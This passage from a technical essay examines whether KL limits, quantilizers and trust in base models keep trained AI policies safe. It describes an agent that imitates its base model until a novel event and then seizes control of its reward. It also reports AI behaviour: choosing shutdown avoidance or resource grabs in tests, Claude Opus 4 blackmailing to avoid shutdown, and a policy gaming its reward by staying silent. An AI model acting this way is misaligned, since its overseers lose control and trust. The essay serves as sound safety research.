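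Newer methods address the drift directly. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, for example, estimates the total variation distance between the sampling and training policies at each token and ignores tokens where that distance is too large. Lambert describes similar filters in the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes. A model can stay within these limits in every round and still end up arbitrarily far from its base.

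## Is the base model the trusted distribution that the argument needs?

Even a strict cap on the density ratio only limits a policy's harm to a multiple of the base model's. The safety argument therefore holds only if the base model rarely does harm in the situations where people will use the policy.

### Three distributions

Trusting a base model because it learned from human writing treats three distributions as the same, though they can differ a lot. For example, an agent that manages a company's email might read a message saying that the company will replace the agent tomorrow.

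The first distribution is what trusted people would do with that inbox. Cohen and colleagues require only that these people avoid the particular outcomes that worry the developer. The second is the training text, which includes conscientious employees but also fraudsters, thrillers and stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. The third is what the base model predicts after a prompt describing it as an AI agent with access to this inbox. Few training documents look like that prompt, so the prediction depends on how the network generalises.

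Only the base model's prediction enters the limit on harm, whatever the people or the text would have done.

### Why closeness does not carry over

Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show that a policy and a trusted person can both be close to the same imitator while the policy is infinitely far from the person. Heads represents a harmful action, which the person never takes and the imitator takes 1% of the time. The policy copies the imitator exactly, so KL(policy‖imitator) is zero. KL(person‖imitator) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But KL(policy‖person) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

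The problem comes from the direction of the KL. Pretraining minimises KL(text‖model), which heavily penalises a model for missing things that people write but hardly penalises it for adding rare things that they don't write. If people take a harmful action once in a trillion cases and the model predicts it once in a million, the error adds only about a millionth of a nat to the training loss. A policy that makes the action 100 times as likely as the base model does would take it 100 million times as often as people do.

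Worst-case ratios, unlike KL, do combine. If τ is the distribution of trusted people, then for every response

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\tau(y)}=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\times\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\tau(y)}$$

If the first factor were at most 100 and the second at most 10, their product would give a cap of 1,000 relative to people. A quantilizer caps the first factor, but nothing in pretraining caps the second.

### Theorem 1: new situations leave room for an optimiser

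The coin example shows that the gap can exist. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that an ideal imitator has such a gap whenever something new happens.

The imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computer program that could be producing the actions it has observed and predicts the next action by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more, and programs that predict the observed actions well gain weight. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of learning that no computer can run exactly. The theorem is that when an unprecedented event occurs, some policy gets almost the maximum reward from then on while staying within a limited KL of the imitator.

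The proof constructs this policy's share of the imitator's beliefs:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and takes few bits to describe.
2. For every program the imitator considers, write a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then pursues near-maximal reward. The twin needs some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward function and the target level of reward, plus some fixed code for the search.
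3. The twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Until the event happens, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the original.
4. When the event happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The policy's KL from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, so with natural logarithms the stated limit is about twice as large.) If Δ were 20 bits, the KL would be at most 13.9 nats over the rest of the agent's life, however long that was.

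Step 4 limits every density ratio, not just the average of their logarithms. With Δ at 20 bits, no course of action is more than about a million times as likely under this policy as under the imitator. A cap on the worst-case ratio would therefore have to be below a million to exclude the policy, even if the people being imitated would never behave as it does.

More training data helps very little. The only change to the proof is that a new event takes more bits to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of the next round-numbered date is always new and easy to describe. An agent can imitate the base model until such an event, using none of its KL allowance, and then behave differently.

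This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that can secure its reward permanently only by taking control of the process that assigns it, and that is capable enough to work this out.

The size of Δ also matters, but the paper doesn't give it. The fixed code has to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, and Cohen and colleagues call this code small. If the extra code took 100 characters at 8 bits each, Δ would be 800 bits, or about 555 nats. A chat reply limited to 10 nats stays far below that, but a long-running agent that moves by 0.02 nats per token would reach it after about 28,000 tokens.

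### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To test whether real models behave even roughly like this, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy from the base model Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral itself played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

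An ordinary KL penalty did not work well. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning. Cohen and colleagues instead built a network that keeps the KL for a whole episode within a fixed budget. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it got much less reward than the others.

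With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns use few tokens, so many of them fit into an episode. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the policy to change the spacing or force every reply to be empty, but it used most of the budget moving in that direction, with moderate success.

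GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the less optimised teacher, with margins of error of at most about five percentage points.

| Less optimised teacher | More optimised teacher | Less optimised judged better | Less optimised judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| base model | 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
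| 10 nats | 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL available per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and became more frequent with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch to silence.

A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly suspects that a KL penalty keeps individual sentences natural but hardly constrains long-term plans, so a model can write "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in blatant reward hacking. KL over a whole response does include the choice of a plan, but counts it only once no matter how much fluent text follows, as in the earlier example where the first token decided between refusing and complying.

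### Does the experiment show that the base model misrepresents people?

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that as many as one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) such conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If the rate is lower than that, they argue, the 10-nat policy must be more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training data. The policy would then be closer to the base model than to the data the base model imitates.

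This calculation holds only if the policy is almost always silent. The two-outcome inequality from earlier allows a smaller KL from the data if the policy is silent in only some episodes, even when silence is very rare in the data. The table shows how rare silence must be in the data for the inequality to guarantee a KL above 10 nats.

| Share of the policy's episodes with a silent teacher | Rate in the data must be below |
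|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 96,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 3.8 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

The 10-nat policies were only partly silent. The 20-nat policies were silent much more consistently, but the same argument for them would need a rate of silence in the data below one in 485 million. A looser definition of silence, such as a few empty replies in a conversation, would raise the policy's share but would also raise the rate in the data.

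Nobody measured that rate, and teachers might be silent more often in web text than in real classrooms, since a blank worksheet or a damaged transcript could have speaker labels with nothing after them. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the conclusion. The conclusion may well be right, because the inequality gives only a minimum for the KL and the policy could differ from the data in other ways.

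Cohen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm, and both Mixtral and the reinforcement learning were too weak to test the theorem directly. The theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple to describe. The experiment doesn't test that step, because silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal. It does show that a policy can, with little KL divergence from the base model, start a simple pattern that the base model is then likely to continue.

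In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compares the result to adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give almost any answer. The commenter suggests checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole, but notes that someone would have to test whether summaries of strange behaviour get low probabilities.

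### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of leading explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

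For example, suppose that two explanations remain:

| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| send the report | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| wait | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| delete the log | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ask for help | | | 0.3 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two columns, so it would sometimes delete the log even if explanation A were true, whereas the cautious imitator never would. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the cautious imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The same is true of each density ratio, so a quantilizer's cap relative to the cautious imitator would also hold relative to the demonstrator.

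A threshold α determines how many explanations stay in the set. The imitator drops an explanation when its weight is less than α times the combined weight of that explanation and all the more probable ones. The true explanation stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its starting weight, so α may have to be extremely small. If the shortest program for the demonstrator had 1,000 bits, a 99% guarantee would need an α of about 10⁻³⁰³, and a program for human behaviour would surely be longer. With so many explanations in the set, some of them would give conflicting predictions about almost everything at first, and the imitator would keep requesting help.

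The requests become rarer. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over all time is finite, so the probability of asking can be 10% or more only finitely many times. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number of such times is small, and nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might be a step towards an efficient approximation, but where catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations. Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling, described earlier, also favours responses to which several models assign high probability and abstains when the models disagree.

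Staying close to people also limits what an agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best. One forum commenter says the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that extrapolating rewards to new situations is difficult too, so imitation may be no more limited than reinforcement learning. The first commenter then gives the example of curing malaria, which most people would reward even if the steps looked nothing like what they would do. The example is fair, but it depends on people being able to recognise a real cure and on the unfamiliar steps doing no harm of their own.

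### Can a prompt produce a trusted distribution?

Less formally, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a task, and that their plan follows. The model's continuations would be the trusted distribution, and a quantilizer would pick from the best of them.

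A single sample should be about as safe as a random person who fits the prompt, though that person might wrongly believe they are good. It is also no more capable than that person. The prompt could specify an extremely capable person, but such people can do more damage. The post's hypothetical example is a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

Drawing many samples and keeping the best moves the output further from what ordinary people write. The selected text might come from the same biologist on the best day of their life, or from a biologist more able than anyone alive. It might also come from a simulated deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. If that AI writes excellent plans, it would score well, so harder selection could favour it over real people. Selection can still make such an author at most 1/q times as likely as before,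 but nobody knows how often the model simulates one to begin with. The post concludes that a quantilizer adds little, because any extra capability brings extra danger and 1/q samples are a lot to draw for log₂(1/q) bits of selection.

In the replies, one commenter objects that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of optimiser when the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough, not to make generative models safer. The commenter suggests that training a student model on the filtered outputs could reduce the compute needed for sampling, and worries more about training distributions that are unsafe to begin with than about the trade-off between filtering and safety. That priority seems right, because with q = 0.01 selection multiplies a risk by at most 100, while an error about the starting distribution could be a factor of millions.

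As derived earlier, the guarantee can hold even if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, provided that the average cost under the trusted distribution is finite and hidden gains are limited. So it is too strong to say, as another reply does, that the guarantee disappears without an upper limit. But unlimited costs make the average hard to check, because samples will usually miss the rare actions that dominate it.

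Carey argues in a short forum comment that a prompted language model can be seen as a quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt. Conditioning on the prompt divides the probability of every text that begins with it by q. For a long prompt with a log-probability of −200, this multiplies the probability by about 10⁸⁷, so the safety of human text in general guarantees almost nothing about what follows one unusual prompt. The developer has to trust the model's continuations of that prompt directly.

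### What base models choose when prompted as an AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured some of those continuations in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona.

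Their test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, that would help an AI pursue many different goals. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned action when the prompt described them as AI assistants.

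| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| about 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| about 1% added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% means that the base model only slightly preferred the aligned action. Lack of ability doesn't fully explain this weak preference, because models of the same size chose the aligned action more often after different pretraining. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

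These rates would be far too high for the safety argument. At 9%, any cap on the ratio above about 11 gives a limit over 100%. But the questions deliberately offer a tempting bad option, which would come up much less often in ordinary use. The rates are also weak evidence of how often a base model would come up with deception or power-seeking when writing its own plan, because choosing between two printed actions is much easier than inventing one and carrying it out.

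Moving away from the base model sometimes helped. After post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The model trained with added documents on aligned AI stayed at 9%. Keeping the first model as close as possible to its base would have preserved a worse distribution than the one post-training produced.

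OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues did not test frontier models, frontier-scale training for reasoning, or realistic agentic settings. Evidence from Anthropic comes closer to such settings but is less informative about base models. In a test scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now thinks the main cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

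Anthropic's remedy included stories in which fictional AI characters face similar situations, choose differently and explain why. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the company's blackmail test. In a technical post, Anthropic says that documents consistent with its written principles, high-quality example responses and varied reinforcement learning environments each reduced misbehaviour in tests unlike the training data. Most of these experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base model, which predate the publication of the blackmail test, so their training data couldn't have included accounts of it. The results are consistent with fiction having shaped the model's behaviour, but successful retraining doesn't prove where the behaviour came from or measure how often the base model itself would blackmail.

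*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers another reason to look at the characters in the training text. In its experiments, models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits carried over to the assistant. The paper also cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found features of malicious personas in a base model and traced misbehaviour after post-training to them.

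### When the training text comes from other models

Some developers now begin shaping the assistant's character during pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) start from the view that a base model learns to simulate many personas and that post-training builds the assistant from them. They inserted short first-person reflections, which a Qwen model wrote following a list of principles, into about 10% of the training documents. A special marker introduced each reflection and, later, the assistant's replies.

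After the marker, such a base model therefore predicts largely what another language model wrote. After identical post-training, models with 3 billion parameters that had seen the reflections throughout pretraining followed the principles better than models that had seen them only at the end. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas, by about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment and 19 in the larger one. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their benefit from adding documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. The two teams used different kinds of text and different tests, so the best timing remains unclear.

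A quantilizer's trusted distribution must rarely produce harmful actions, but it doesn't have to be human. Engineering that distribution could work better than hoping that web text is safe enough. But developers would then have to justify trusting the principles, the model that wrote the reflections, and how the network generalises from them. They could no longer justify trusting the base model by saying that it imitates people.

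That reason is also weakening for models trained on ordinary web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones. These are shares of pages, and developers filter web text heavily before training, so the share in a given training set could be quite different.

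Human-likeness and safety are separate questions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the base model as a stand-in for people, but people also lie and write about lying. The base model also becomes a worse stand-in for people as more of its training text comes from AI assistants.

Assistant transcripts in the pretraining data also change what a distance from the base model measures. In the France example, the policy was 19 times as likely as the base model to give the three-token answer, mainly because the base model gave the end marker a probability of only 0.10. A base model trained on many assistant transcripts might give it 0.70. The policy would then be less than three times as likely as the base model to give that answer, even though its behaviour had not changed.
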